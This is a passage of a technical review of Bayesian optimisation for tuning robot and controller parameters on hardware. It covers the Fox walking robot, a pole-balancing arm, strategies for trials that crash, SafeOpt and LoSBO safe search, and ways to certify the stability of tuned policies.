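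The weights in the scoring formula must stay fixed during the search. In the arm experiment, the design calculation that produces the gains also uses weights, and the search varied only those. If it had varied both sets, it could have improved the score simply by shrinking all the weights.

A simple score can cover several aims at once. In *Bayesian Optimization for Learning Gaits under Uncertainty*, Calandra, Seyfarth and colleagues (2016) scored the two-legged robot Fox by its average speed over three 12-second runs. A fallen robot stops making progress, so this score favours reliable gaits as well as fast ones, without a separate penalty for falls.

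### Noise, first trials and budget

A few repeated runs of one configuration give only a rough estimate of the noise. If five runs have a standard deviation of s, and the noise is normal, a 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from 0.6s to 2.9s. That is precise enough to set a prior on the noise variance, but not to fix its value. The noise also tends to differ between configurations. The arm's cost had a standard deviation of 0.11 over five runs with the original gains and 0.058 with the tuned ones. Fox's speed varied by about 0.01 metres per second for gaits that always walked or always fell, and by up to 0.04 for gaits that fell occasionally. It therefore makes sense to repeat a mediocre configuration as well as a good one.

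Repeating every configuration is usually wasteful, because the surrogate already pools information from neighbouring trials. Calandra and colleagues averaged three runs per trial because the standard model assumes equal noise everywhere, and averaging reduced the differences in noise. The total effort of a search is then measured in runs, so 80 trials on Fox meant 240 runs and 48 minutes of walking.

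Stenger and colleagues recommend starting with d + 4 configurations, where d is the number of parameters, so a policy with four parameters would start with eight. A Sobol sequence is a good way to place them because it fills the space more evenly than random draws do. Stenger and colleagues cite a comparison on artificial test functions in which this small start usually beat a larger one. That is plausible, since the initial configurations are chosen without using each other's results. Marco and colleagues began their two-weight searches with the original setting and the four corners of the range. Testing every corner is practical with two parameters, but with ten there are 1,024 corners.

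Most people fix the budget in advance, often from the machine time available. Some of it should go to rerunning the final configuration alongside the original one, because the scores from the search overstate the winner's performance. Other stopping rules end the search when the result is good enough, or when the surrogate predicts little further improvement. A rule based on the surrogate is only as reliable as the surrogate. If its lengthscales are too long, it will underestimate the remaining improvement and the search will end too early.

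A search also needs a baseline. Stenger and colleagues ask for at least a comparison with Sobol points over the same number of trials, to show whether the model helps. For a working machine, the existing settings are an equally important baseline. In simulation, Khosravi and colleagues compared their results with an exhaustive grid and with standard tuning rules such as Ziegler–Nichols, which calculates gains from a simple test of the machine.

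### Why a fixed structure saves trials

The arm's policy recalculates its command a thousand times a second. Its formula already determines what to do when the pole leans left, so the search only has to solve a static problem, finding the two or four numbers that give the lowest cost. Reinforcement learning on a neural network's weights starts without such a formula. It must learn from experience which actions suit which situations and how each action affects later rewards, and it has thousands or millions of weights to adjust.

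The structure also limits what tuning can achieve. Fox's policy cycles through four states, two for each leg's swing, and moves to the next state when the joints reach certain angles. It has no state for recovering from a stumble, and no choice of parameters can add one. A neural network could in principle learn to recover. Stenger and colleagues acknowledge that deep reinforcement learning often outperforms classical controllers on complex tasks, given enough data.

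One set of experiments comes close to separating the effect of the structure from the effect of the search. Röfer, Nematollahi and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Optimization for Sample-Efficient Policy Improvement in Robotic Manipulation*, had a robot arm open a sliding hatch, a drawer and a door. A person demonstrated each task ten times by remote control, and a statistical model of those movements became the starting policy. Either Bayesian optimisation or a reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusted that model. (The surrogate was a random forest instead of a Gaussian process, because there were up to 70 parameters.)

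In simulation, Bayesian optimisation needed 134 episodes on average to reach a success rate of 80%, and reinforcement learning needed 222. Both averages count a failure to reach 80% as 500 episodes, the full length of a run. By the end, reinforcement learning had a slightly higher success rate, 90.0% against 87.6%. On the real robot, where each search had only 100 episodes, Bayesian optimisation reached 80% after 27 episodes on average and reinforcement learning after 71, with a failure counted as 100. Bayesian optimisation also had the higher success rate on the robot, 88.4% against 76.9%.

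When both methods start from the same structured policy, Bayesian optimisation reaches 80% about 1.7 times as fast in simulation and 2.6 times as fast on the real robot. Most of the gap between tens of trials and millions of interactions must therefore come from the structure and, in this case, the demonstrations. The methods were not perfectly matched, because the reinforcement-learning agent also received force readings and could readjust the policy during an episode, which may explain why it did better in the long run.

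The number of interactions also matters less when they are easy to run. Schoellig and colleagues describe training in simulation and then moving the policy to the robot as common practice. Bayesian optimisation is most useful when no simulator is good enough for this.

### The pole-balancing arm

Marco and colleagues checked their results more carefully than researchers do in many demonstrations. They ran the original gains five times before the first search and the recommended gains five times after it. The average cost fell from 1.12 to 0.76, a drop of more than six standard errors, so luck is not a plausible explanation. The original gains came from the best linear model they had, and 20 trials on the real arm still cut the cost by almost a third.

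With the longer pole, which the original gains could not balance, a search over two weights reached a cost of 0.059 after 20 trials. A search over four weights reached 0.040 after 46 trials, and four more trials brought no improvement. The lower cost may not be due to the extra weights, because the four-weight search also ran more than twice as many trials.

These counts leave out some of the work. Marco and colleagues first ran a few experiments to choose priors for the lengthscales and the noise. When the arm exceeded its safety limits, they stopped the run and recorded a fixed penalty, 3.0 in the two-weight searches and 5.0 in the four-weight one. They restarted the four-weight search twice to adjust this penalty and the kernel's settings, and the 46 trials exclude the abandoned attempts. They name the amount of "prior engineering" as a key question for automatic tuning.

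They also did not test any other optimiser. They expected entropy search, their acquisition function, to need fewer trials than the alternatives, but left the comparison to future work. They thought a grid search or a patient person could probably have solved the two-weight problem as well.

### The walking robot

Calandra and colleagues compared methods on Fox, a robot with motors at its hips and knees. A boom holds it upright from the side and guides it in a circle. In the main comparison, each method tuned the four joint angles at which the policy changes state. Each Bayesian search began with three random configurations and used one of three acquisition functions: the confidence bound, expected improvement, or the older probability of improvement, which ignores the size of a gain. The researchers ran each search once with fitted lengthscales and once with lengthscales that an expert had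 chosen.

| Method | Best speed, fitted lengthscales (m/s) | Best speed, expert's lengthscales (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Grid search | 0.148 | – |
| Random search | 0.142 | – |
| Expected improvement | 0.232 | 0.266 |
| Probability of improvement | 0.328 | 0.254 |
| Confidence bound | 0.337 | 0.255 |

Fox fell regularly at speeds below 0.15 metres per second and did not fall above 0.25. The grid and random searches therefore never found a usable gait, while the confidence bound found one in fewer than 30 trials.

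Expected improvement did worst of the three rules with fitted lengthscales because the fit made them too long. The model's uncertainty about untested settings was then too low, so the search explored too little. The expert's shorter lengthscales improved the results for expected improvement but were too long for the other two rules. When Calandra and colleagues later fitted a model to all their data, some of the lengthscales were half the expert's values.

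Each entry in the table comes from a single search, so the ranking could easily change if the searches were repeated. With noise of up to 0.04, there is no real difference between 0.328 and 0.337. Random search may also have been unlucky. Calandra and colleagues estimate that only about 1% of the parameter space produces walking, and at that rate 80 random trials would miss every walking gait 45% of the time. A mechanical failure also ended the confidence-bound search after 57 trials, but this can only have hurt that method's result, and it still came first.

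The confidence bound was then used to tune eight parameters, the four angles and four motor voltages. After 80 trials it had found a gait of 0.45 metres per second, close to the hardware's maximum, which Fox kept up for two minutes without falling. It took much of the first 60 trials to discover that the hip motors need enough voltage to swing a leg forward. Someone who knew this beforehand could have raised the lower bound on those voltages and avoided many of the trials. Calandra and colleagues say that tuning Fox by hand can take many days and had produced slower, less reliable gaits.

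Fox walked in circles on a boom, so its inner leg followed a smaller circle and the best hip angles differed by about 5 degrees between the legs. The search tuned the gait for these conditions, and the experiments do not show how well it would work in a straight line or without support.

Calandra and colleagues also ran a simulated control problem with a known solution. They repeated a search over eight gains 50 times, with 200 steps each time. On average, the recommended gains performed about 3% worse than the exact optimum. This is good evidence that the method can find near-optimal settings, though the problem was much smoother than tuning a walking robot.

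### A benchmark with repeated searches

Stenger and colleagues repeated each method 20 times, because a single search can do well by luck. The simulated task was to swing a pole up on a moving cart. The policy had four parameters, and every search had 40 trials. The Bayesian searches differed only in their acquisition function. Each began with five Sobol points, fewer than the d + 4 that Stenger and colleagues recommend in the same paper.

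| Method | Median final cost | Interquartile range | Time per search (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sobol points only | 4647 | 190 | 16 |
| Logarithm of expected improvement | 4310 | 48 | 31 |
| Max-value entropy search | 4321 | 165 | 57 |
| Confidence bound (β = 2) | 4357 | 250 | 31 |

LogEI beat the Sobol points by a statistically significant margin, but its lead over the other two acquisition functions was not significant. This is a reason to give little weight to the large differences between single searches on Fox, though it doesn't prove that the three functions are equally good. The computing time is negligible on a real machine. If each trial lasted 30 seconds, 40 trials would take 20 minutes, and LogEI would add about 15 seconds.

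The improvement over Sobol points was only 7%, probably because the bounds were tight. Three of the four parameters could vary by at most a factor of two, and the fourth by a factor of four. Such tight bounds suggest that somebody already knew roughly where the good settings were, so even points placed without a model could do fairly well. On Fox, where almost all of the space led to falls, the best Bayesian search reached more than twice the speed of random search.

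### The hardware record

The September 2026 review by Stenger and colleagues covers 110 studies published by the end of 2025 that ran every trial on a physical machine. Walking and crawling robots account for 28 of them and laboratory demonstrations such as balanced poles for 26. Another 17 concern robot arms and grippers, and 17 are medical, including work on exoskeletons and artificial legs. Short searches are especially valuable with medical devices, because the right settings differ from person to person and someone has to wear the device during every trial.

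All but one of the studies used a Gaussian process, and the vast majority tuned fewer than ten parameters. Just over half (57) used the plain method, with a single score and no constraints. The most common extension, used in 16 studies, was safe search, which tries to avoid dangerous trials altogether.

The review shows that the method works on a wide variety of machines, but not how often it fails. Stenger and colleagues looked mainly in leading journals and conferences for papers that mention Bayesian optimisation in the title or abstract, and a team whose tuning run found nothing useful would probably not have published there. The review also does not show that other methods would have done worse, because Stenger and colleagues say that rigorous comparisons with other learning and optimisation methods remain scarce. They mention in particular model-based reinforcement learning, which also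 aims to reduce the number of trials needed.

Few of these applications go beyond highly repetitive tasks, so there is less evidence about what happens when the load, the floor or the user changes after tuning. But Khosravi and colleagues tested their tuned drive against disturbances and found that it handled them. To make comparisons easier, Stenger and colleagues have released TuneControl, a set of 34 test problems that are all variants of two systems, the cart with a pole and a pair of connected water tanks.

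## Trials that fail, and searching without failures

Some configurations make the system fail. For example, a robot may fall over, an operator may press the emergency stop, or a training run may run out of memory. A failure can damage the machine, but even a harmless one returns no usable score, and the surrogate needs a score for every trial.

The right method depends on how much damage a failure does. If a fall only wastes a minute, the search can tolerate some crashes and use them as data. Every trial has to be safe when a fall would destroy the robot, and this is much harder to achieve. Stenger and colleagues separate both cases from ordinary constrained optimisation, where each trial returns a score and only the final configuration has to satisfy the constraints.

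### Why a fixed penalty misleads the model

One remedy is to record a large penalty for each crash, but the tuner has to guess its size before knowing what normal scores look like. *Classified Regression for Bayesian Optimization* (Marco, Baumann and colleagues, 2019) explains why the tuner can't take a sensible value from the failed trial itself. The objective value of an unstable run may be orders of magnitude larger than that of a stable one, the run stops too early for a fair comparison, and the sensor data may be lost.

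The toy system x' = x² + u shows the effect of a bad guess. Its cost is infinite for gains up to 1 and lowest, at 1.93, near a gain of 2. Suppose the first of three trials crashed at a gain of 1, and the other two returned costs of 2.16 at a gain of 3 and 3.01 at a gain of 5. The surrogate has a prior mean of 3, a signal variance of 1, a squared-exponential kernel with a lengthscale of 1, and no noise.

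If the tuner records the crash as a cost of 10, the model predicts a cost of 6.28 at a gain of 2, with a standard deviation of 0.59. The true cost there is more than seven standard deviations lower. The confidence bound with β = 2 then places the next trial at a gain of about 3.8, on the wrong side of the best trial so far.

The penalty also worsens the model's fit elsewhere. With only the two successful scores, a lengthscale of 2 fits about as well as one close to zero. Once the penalty is added, the longer lengthscale makes the scores more than a trillion times less probable than the shorter one does. Refitting the signal variance removes most of that difference, but it raises the assumed standard deviation of the cost from 1 to at least 4, even though the true cost stays between 1.93 and 3.01 for gains from 1.2 to 5. Stenger and Abel (2022) describe the same effect in *Benchmark of Bayesian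 Optimization and Metaheuristics for Control Engineering Tuning Problems*, where one cliff in the cost produces a short lengthscale that makes the model worse everywhere.

A small penalty for crashes reduces the jump in score between failed and successful trials, but a successful trial may later score worse than the penalty. The crash then ranks above that success, and the tuner may have to change the penalty and start again. Adjusting the penalty was one reason for the restarts in the pole-balancing experiment.

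Leaving the crash out of the data doesn't work either. In the toy example, the lower confidence bound would then be 0.90 at the gain where the trial has just crashed and 1.37 at a gain of 4, so the failed setting would look like the better one to try.

Sometimes the data from before the crash give a natural score, such as the average speed of the walking robot Fox. This requires a task where partial progress is meaningful, and a pole that falls after two seconds has no obvious equivalent score.

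### Virtual data points

Stenger and Abel keep the ordinary surrogate and change only the loss they assign to crashed trials. They fit the model to only the successful trials and use it to predict the loss at each crashed configuration. They then add a multiple of the standard deviation to make the estimate pessimistic, and limit the result to the range of losses from the successful trials. They treat this virtual loss as data in the search and recalculate it in every round.

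In the toy example, a model fitted to the two successful trials predicts a cost of 2.88 at a gain of 1, with a standard deviation of 0.99. Adding one standard deviation gives 3.88, which exceeds the worst successful score, so the virtual cost is capped at that score, 3.01. The predicted cost at a gain of 2 falls from 6.28 to 2.55. The confidence bound is now equally low near gains of 2.2 and 3.8, so the search may well try the good region next.

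The method needs no second model and works with any acquisition function. Stenger and Abel found that it needed fewer trials than standard Bayesian optimisation on their simulated controllers, many of which had large regions where trials crash. *Local Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning with Crash Constraints* (2024) combines it with a local search to tune a controller on real hardware. The drawback of the cap is that a crash never looks worse than the worst success, so the model marks no region as forbidden, and the search may crash several times in the same region before it moves away.

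### Modelling the chance of a crash

Another approach models failure separately from the score. The surrogate for the score uses only successful trials, so it never sees a cliff. A second model estimates the probability that a configuration will succeed, and the acquisition function multiplies the two:

α(θ) = EI(θ) × Γ(θ), with Γ(θ) = Pr(g₁(θ) ≤ c₁) × … × Pr(g_m(θ) ≤ c_m).

Each g is a quantity that must stay below its limit c, such as a motor current or a temperature. EI is the expected improvement over the best successful trial. Until a trial succeeds, there is nothing to improve on, so the search maximises Γ alone.

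In the toy example, the expected improvements at gains of 1, 2 and 4 are 0.14, 0.18 and 0.09. Suppose the second model gives these gains a 10%, 60% and 95% chance of success. Multiplying each expected improvement by its chance of success gives 0.01, 0.11 and 0.09, so the search tries a gain of 2 despite the 40% chance of failure. It would try 4 instead if the chance of success at 2 were below about 47%.

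If each trial is recorded only as "worked" or "crashed", the second model has to be a classifier. This wastes information whenever the cause of failure is measurable. Suppose a robot's motors cut out at 20 amps. A jump that drew 19 amps and one that drew 5 both count as successes, though the first nearly failed. Ordinary regression on the current would use this information, but it also needs readings from the failed jumps, which may not provide them.

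Marco and colleagues built a Gaussian process that accepts both kinds of data. In their 2019 version, the function being modelled is the cost itself. They define the instability threshold c as the worst cost that any stable configuration produces. A successful trial is then a noisy reading of a cost below c, while a crash reveals only that the cost is above c. For a true cost f and a reading y, the likelihood is

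- for a success, the normal density of y around f if f ≤ c, and zero otherwise;
- for a crash, 1 if f ≥ c, and zero otherwise.

The method estimates c along with the lengthscales. The posterior is no longer exactly normal, so the software approximates it with a normal distribution.

This version suits problems where the cost rises towards the edge of stability, but in other problems the best settings lie right beside the crashes. For example, a robot's highest jump may need almost enough current to trip the motors. A smooth model of the cost would then again overestimate the cost near the edge. In *Robot Learning with Crash Constraints*, Marco, Baumann and colleagues (2020) apply the same likelihood to the constraint instead of the cost and combine it with the product formula above. They tested this method on a four-legged robot that reported its jump height and motor current only after successful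 jumps. The search found significantly higher jumps than manual tuning had. The method is the most principled of these remedies, but it requires a second Gaussian process and a measurable cause of failure.

### SafeOpt

None of these methods prevents crashes. SafeOpt, which Yanan Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, tries to avoid every unsafe trial. It maximises a score that must not fall below a threshold, J_min, and it needs at least one configuration known to be safe, which may perform poorly.

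Berkenkamp and colleagues adapted it for their drone. Their version works on a finite grid of configurations and computes two bounds for each one from the Gaussian process:

u(θ) = μ(θ) + βσ(θ) and l(θ) = μ(θ) − βσ(θ).

Each round has five steps.

1. Find the safe set S, which contains every configuration with l(θ) ≥ J_min.
2. Find the potential maximisers, the members of S whose upper bound u(θ) is at least as high as the best lower bound. Any of them could still be the best configuration.
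3. Find the potential expanders. For each member of S, add an imaginary trial that returns its upper bound u(θ). If this would bring any new configuration into S, the member is an expander.
4. Among the maximisers and expanders, run the configuration with the largest gap between u and l.
5. Add the score to the data and update the model.

At the end, SafeOpt recommends the member of S with the highest lower bound. The search can only reach configurations connected to the starting one through safe settings, so it will normally not find a better region that lies beyond a band of unsafe ones.

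The safe set grows in short steps. Suppose the threshold and the prior mean are both 0, the signal variance is 1, the noise standard deviation is 0.1, and the starting configuration scored 2. With a squared-exponential kernel and β = 2, SafeOpt accepts every configuration within 0.82 lengthscales of the start. With β = 3, the distance falls to 0.60 lengthscales. Both distances are proportional to the lengthscale the tuner assumes, so if that is twice the true one, the search steps twice as far as it should.

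### The quadrotor experiment

Berkenkamp and colleagues tuned the two gains that convert a drone's position error and velocity into a target pitch angle. Separate controllers handled the other directions. In each trial the drone had five seconds to move one metre sideways, and the score penalised tracking error and control effort. The search covered a grid of 10,000 pairs of gains between −0.6 and 0.1, starting from (−0.4, −0.4), which was stable but slow. The researchers set the threshold a little below the starting performance, because a threshold equal to it would have prevented the search from accepting any neighbouring gains.

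The search ran 30 trials, and none fell below the threshold. It began with three trials close to the starting point, then spread out to enlarge the safe set, and finally concentrated on the best region. The recommended gains gave a fast, smooth response. An ordinary confidence-bound search would have started with gains of (0.1, 0.1), where the uncertainty was largest, and these make the drone unstable.

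This shows that a cautious search can improve a real machine in two and a half minutes of scored flight. It is weak evidence about safety, however, because if each trial had a 5% chance of violating the threshold, about one run in five would still complete 30 trials without a violation. The result also relied on settings the researchers chose by hand, including β = 2 and a lengthscale of 0.05 for both gains.

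### What the guarantee requires

SafeOpt's theory promises that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no trial in the whole search is unsafe. The promise holds only if the true function stays between the two bounds everywhere and in every round. For a noise variance of at most 1, a value of β that ensures this is

β = B + (R/σₙ) √(ln det(I + K/σₙ²) + 2 ln(1/δ)).

R describes the spread of the noise and equals its standard deviation if the noise is normal. B is an upper bound on the true function's norm, which measures how large and how rough the function is relative to the kernel. With a squared-exponential kernel of signal variance 1, any function that rises from 0 to 1 over one lengthscale has a norm of at least 1.26, and any that does so over a tenth of a lengthscale has a norm of at least 10.

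A large norm slows the search. If B = 10 and δ = 0.01 in the example above, β is 13.7 after one trial. SafeOpt can then accept only configurations within 0.10 lengthscales of the start, compared with 0.82 for β = 2.

This helps explain why practice departs from the theory. Stenger and colleagues report that most applications set β to 2 or 3, and that many fix the kernel's lengthscales and variances by hand. The usual choice is a Matérn-3/2 kernel with short lengthscales, which is cautious, but it is often unclear how to know the right values for an unknown function. They cite a 2019 application by Wischnewski and colleagues that reported safety violations because these values were wrong. Fitting the values during the search would not solve this, because the early trials have to be safe before there are enough data for a fit.

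### The criticism by Fiedler and colleagues

In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) tested how much the shortcut matters. They generated 100 random functions of one parameter, each with a norm of 10, and ran every method 10,000 times on each function. Each run had 20 trials, with a permitted failure probability δ of 1%. Performance is how far the search got from the threshold towards the best possible score, as a share of the gap between them.

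| Method | Runs that never got started | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 1.9% | 4.0% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, norm bound 2.5 (too low) | 3.2% | 0.9% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, norm bound 10 (correct) | 30.4% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| SafeOpt, norm bound 20 (too high) | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 76.7% |
| LoSBO | 0.02% | 0% | 0% | 90.9% |

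With β = 2, the worst function produced 2,862 unsafe runs out of 10,000. The average over all functions was much lower, but someone tuning a machine doesn't know which kind of function they have. The theoretical β prevented violations when the norm bound was correct, but it also stopped almost a third of the runs from getting started. Doubling the bound as a precaution stopped two thirds.

More fundamentally, Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known ways to characterise the norm and found none that turns an engineer's knowledge of a machine into a numerical upper bound on it. In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, a shorter account for control engineers, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) conclude that nobody can currently ensure the practical safety of a SafeOpt-type method that depends on such a bound.

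The experiments do not show how often β = 2 fails on real machines, because the researchers chose how rough the test functions were. Fiedler and colleagues acknowledge that SafeOpt has worked well in robotics, and Stenger and colleagues think the usual shortcuts may still produce usefully cautious behaviour, though this is weaker than a guarantee. The criticism of the guarantee seems correct, since replacing the theoretical β with 2 means the theorem's conditions are no longer satisfied.

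### Safety from a limit on the slope

LoSBO, the replacement that Fiedler and colleagues propose, takes the Gaussian process out of the safety check. It assumes that the score changes by at most L per unit of distance between configurations (a Lipschitz bound), and that no measurement is wrong by more than E. After a trial at θₜ returns the score yₜ, the safe set gains every configuration θ with

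yₜ − E − L·d(θₜ, θ) ≥ J_min,

where d is the distance. The proof takes one line. The true score at θₜ is at least yₜ − E, and moving to θ can lower it by at most L·d, so the true score at θ is at least J_min. If a trial scores 2 above the threshold, E is 0.2 and L is 5, everything within a distance of 0.36 is safe.

LoSBO's safety guarantee is certain if its assumptions hold, unlike SafeOpt's. The Gaussian process still chooses which safe configuration to run, so a wrong lengthscale or β can waste trials without making them unsafe. LoSBO has no proof that it will explore properly, though it performed best in the table.

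Safety now depends on L, a limit on the slope, which an engineer can interpret more easily than a norm and might derive from physics or a good simulation. But in the experiments, Fiedler and colleagues computed L from the true function and added 10%, which no one can do on a real machine. The assumption that L is finite is also weakest near the edge of stability. In the toy system, the cost rises without limit as the gain falls towards 1, so no finite L is valid there. For neural-network training, the border between stable and divergent settings can be fractal. Common noise models, such as the normal distribution, also place no upper limit E on the noise.

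In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) keep the norm but estimate it from the data, with a statistical guarantee, so users don't have to guess it. They report better performance and safety than earlier methods in simulations and on a real inverted pendulum. However, the data can come only from configurations that the search already considers safe, so the estimate requires further assumptions about the function elsewhere.

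### More parameters and several safety limits

A grid grows exponentially with the number of parameters, so Fiedler and colleagues put the practical limit for grid-based SafeOpt at about three parameters. LoSBO's safe set is a collection of balls around the configurations already tried, so their grid-free variant searches each ball for the highest upper confidence bound with ordinary optimisation software.

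*Efficient safe learning for controller tuning with experimental validation* (Zagorowska, König and colleagues, 2023) also removes the grid, but keeps SafeOpt's definitions of maximisers and expanders. It fits one Gaussian process to the score and another to each safety limit, and counts a configuration as safe only if it meets every limit. On an industrial positioning machine, the method tracked the target 30% better than an established safe method and needed a seventh of the computation of a grid search.

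Machines with several control loops need even more parameters. *Safe Bayesian Optimization for Complex Control Systems via Additive Gaussian Processes* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) tunes all six gains of an electric motor together, two for its speed loop and four for its two current loops. The kernel is a sum of terms, each covering one gain or a small group of gains. If the score is a sum of separate effects, a trial gives information about every configuration that shares one of its gain values, even if the other five differ. The search first enlarges the safe set by testing the most uncertain points on its edge, then looks for the best score inside it.

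In five searches of 100 trials each, the best controller this method found raised the performance score from 11.7 to 28.8, compared with 23.7 for the next-best method. Overshoot fell from 11.8 to 1.0 radians per second. These searches used a kernel that included every possible interaction among the six gains, so they do not test whether the simpler sum is enough.

The five searches also recorded 39 threshold violations. Most involved the minimum performance score, and most of the rest involved the limit on steady-state error. Neither threshold protects the motor from damage. The third limit, on the energy of the control signal, does protect the motor, and Wang and colleagues saw no damaging behaviour under it. Still, the violations show that the confidence bounds can fail on real hardware, and the bound on signal energy rests on the same kind of model. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend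 physical interlocks and emergency stops for safety-critical machines, and advise against relying on the search alone to protect a drone.

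## Showing that a tuned policy is stable

A policy that scored well on average during tuning may still fail from an untested starting state. For example, the system x' = −x + x³ diverges from any start beyond ±1, but it would pass every trial that started between those points.

Linear stability analysis often can't rule out such failures, but four other kinds of evidence can help.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it relies on |
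|---|---|---|
| A Lyapunov function | Every start in a region returns to the equilibrium | A condition that holds at every state in the region |
| A design that is stable for all parameters | Every configuration in the search is stable | The proof's assumptions about the machine |
| A search for counterexamples | The policy can fail | A way to run the policy under chosen conditions |
| Independent random runs | Failures are rarer than some rate | Test conditions that match those of real use |

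### Lyapunov functions

A Lyapunov function V gives each state a number that is zero at the equilibrium and positive at every other state nearby. V must also decrease along every path of the closed loop. For x' = f(x) with a single variable, V changes at the rate V' = (dV/dx) f(x), so one can check that V decreases without solving the equation. If the policy acts in discrete steps, the condition is V(xₖ₊₁) − V(xₖ) < 0.

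For x' = −x + x³, the choice V = x² gives

V' = 2x(−x + x³) = −2x²(1 − x²).

This is negative whenever x is between −1 and 1 but not zero. At x = 0.5, V falls at a rate of 0.375, while at x = 1.1 it rises at a rate of 0.51. If V starts at or below any number c less than 1, it can never rise above c, so the state stays in that range and moves towards zero. Since c can be as close to 1 as we like, the state returns to zero from every start between −1 and 1, which is infinitely many starts and more than any set of trials could cover.

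With several variables, a path can leave a region while V is still falling and enter states where V rises, so the proof must also show that paths stay inside the region. *Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection* (2025) uses both conditions to train policies. At every state in a chosen region, V must fall by a set margin and the next state must lie in the region.

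If one candidate for V fails, the system may still be stable. The system x' = −x + 4y, y' = −y returns to zero from every starting point, but V = x² + y² increases at first when the system starts at x = y = 1. The function V = x² + 8y² decreases from every starting point other than zero, which proves that the system is stable. The main difficulty with the method is that there is no general procedure for finding a suitable function.

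### Adding stability to the search

Some controllers provide a candidate for V. A model predictive controller uses a model to predict the next few steps, finds the inputs with the lowest predicted cost, applies the first of them, and then plans again. The lowest predicted cost from a state, called the value function, is a natural choice for V because the remaining cost should shrink as the state approaches its target.

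Hirt, Pfefferkorn and colleagues (2024), in *Stability-informed Bayesian Optimization for MPC Cost Function Learning*, turned this into a constraint on the search. They simulated a double pendulum that the controller had to bring upright and hold there. The controller's model had links 20% too long and masses of 2 and 0.5 kilograms, where the true masses were 1 kilogram each. To compensate, a small neural network added a correction to the cost used in planning, and the search tuned the network's 61 weights. Each trial returned a performance score and two measures of constraint violation:

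G₁ = Σ min{0, V(xₖ)} and G₂ = Σ min{0, V(xₖ) − V(xₖ₊₁)}.

Both are zero if V is never negative and never rises during the run. Otherwise, at least one is negative. A separate Gaussian process modelled each of the three numbers, and the acquisition function steeply penalised predicted violations. After ten random configurations and 300 further trials, the best controller brought the pendulum upright faster and with less overshoot than the uncorrected one, and kept V falling throughout the run.

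This is much weaker evidence than the algebra for x' = −x + x³, because the search checked V only at the states the pendulum visited. In the one-variable system, V = x² falls throughout a run from 0.5, but this does not show that it would fall from 1.1. If a value function falls along one path, we learn little more than that the path approached the target. To certify a region, we would have to check the condition throughout it using the true dynamics, which the controller did not have.

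The constraint did not keep the trials safe either. Many configurations violated it, especially early on. Hirt and colleagues explain that the random initial configurations may not include a valid one, and that the penalty allows a violation if the expected gain is large enough. A stable run can also violate the constraint, because the value function may be the wrong choice of V. In a search without the constraint, many runs diverged or settled in the wrong position. But that search used a different model and a smaller network, so the comparison does not show how much the constraint helped.

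A follow-up by Hirt, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2024), *Safe and Stable Closed-Loop Learning for Neural-Network-Supported Model Predictive Control*, replaced the Lyapunov function with a direct limit on the pendulum's motion. If the state starts at a distance D from the target, its distance after k steps must not exceed the larger of ρχᵏD and ν. Since χ is below 1, the limit shrinks at every step until it reaches the small radius ν. The search tuned 43 weights and, much like SafeOpt, used a lower confidence bound to avoid configurations that might exceed the limit. With β = 0.5, 26 of 400 trials exceeded it, and with β = 2 only 3 did.

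The search began with 100 configurations already known to respect the limit. On a real machine, finding that many could take more trials than the whole search on the pole-balancing arm. The choice of β also used the same kind of shortcut that Fiedler and colleagues criticised in SafeOpt.

One can also check for stability before each trial. *UQ-ACE* (2026) fits a range of plausible models to data from earlier trials and uses them to estimate the probability that a candidate is locally stable. If the probability is too low, the candidate is not run on the machine. This should prevent some crashes, but a locally stable policy can still diverge after a large push.

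### Designs that are stable for every parameter

If every configuration in the search is stable, the optimiser only has to improve performance. *Towards Stability in Learning-based Control* (Farahmand and Benosman, 2017) achieves this for machines whose equations are known except for some constants. The optimiser chooses estimates of these constants, and the controller keeps the tracking error bounded even if the estimates are wrong.

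A one-variable version shows how. Let x' = a·q(x) + u, where q is a known function, a is an unknown constant, and the target is x = 0. If the search supplies the estimate b for a, the policy is

u = −x/2 − b·q(x) − x·q(x)².

The first term pulls the state towards zero, and the second cancels the estimated effect of q. The third adds damping where q is large, because a wrong estimate does the most harm there. With e = a − b and V = x²,

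V' = −x² + 2e·x·q − 2x²q² = −x² − 2(xq − e/2)² + e²/2 ≤ −x² + e²/2.

V therefore falls whenever |x| is greater than about 0.71|e|. If the estimate is wrong by 0.4, the state ends up within about 0.28 of zero, and with a perfect estimate it goes to zero. This property is called input-to-state stability, which means that the effect of the starting state dies away and the size of the disturbance (here the estimation error) limits how far from zero the state can remain.

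In *Learning-Based Modular Indirect Adaptive Control for a Class of Nonlinear Systems*, Benosman, Farahmand and Xia (2015) tested the approach on a simulated two-jointed arm with two unknown constants. A confidence-bound search estimated both constants well, and the arm then followed its path more closely. Extremum seeking, a different search method, also worked with the same controller, as expected if stability does not depend on the optimiser.

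The proof assumes that the machine's equations are correct apart from their constants, that the controller knows the full state, and that the inputs can directly counteract the uncertain part. It also assumes that the motors can deliver whatever force the formula specifies, so the guarantee no longer holds if they saturate. A bounded error can still be large. In the one-variable case, an estimate that is wrong by 10 allows a lasting error of about 7.

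Newer designs apply the idea to neural networks. *PAC-Bayesian Optimal Control with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (2025) starts with a machine that is already stable or that another controller has stabilised. It then adds a network that responds to disturbances with corrections. The network's structure ensures that the corrections die out whenever the disturbances do, so the machine stays stable for every setting of the weights. *Free Parametrization of L_2-Bounded Structured State-Space Controllers for Nonlinear Control* (2026) instead limits how much the network can amplify its input, so that errors cannot keep growing as they pass round the loop. The paper's example is a group of mobile robots that must hold a formation and avoid collisions.

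These guarantees hold even if training stops too early. But *Constrained Performance Boosting Control for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) warns that they don't ensure good performance or keep the state within its limits. A stable robot can still hit a wall on its way to the target. *Characterizing all locally exponentially stabilizing controllers* (2026) adds that complex robots can be hard to stabilise in the first place, and settles for local stability around a linear controller.

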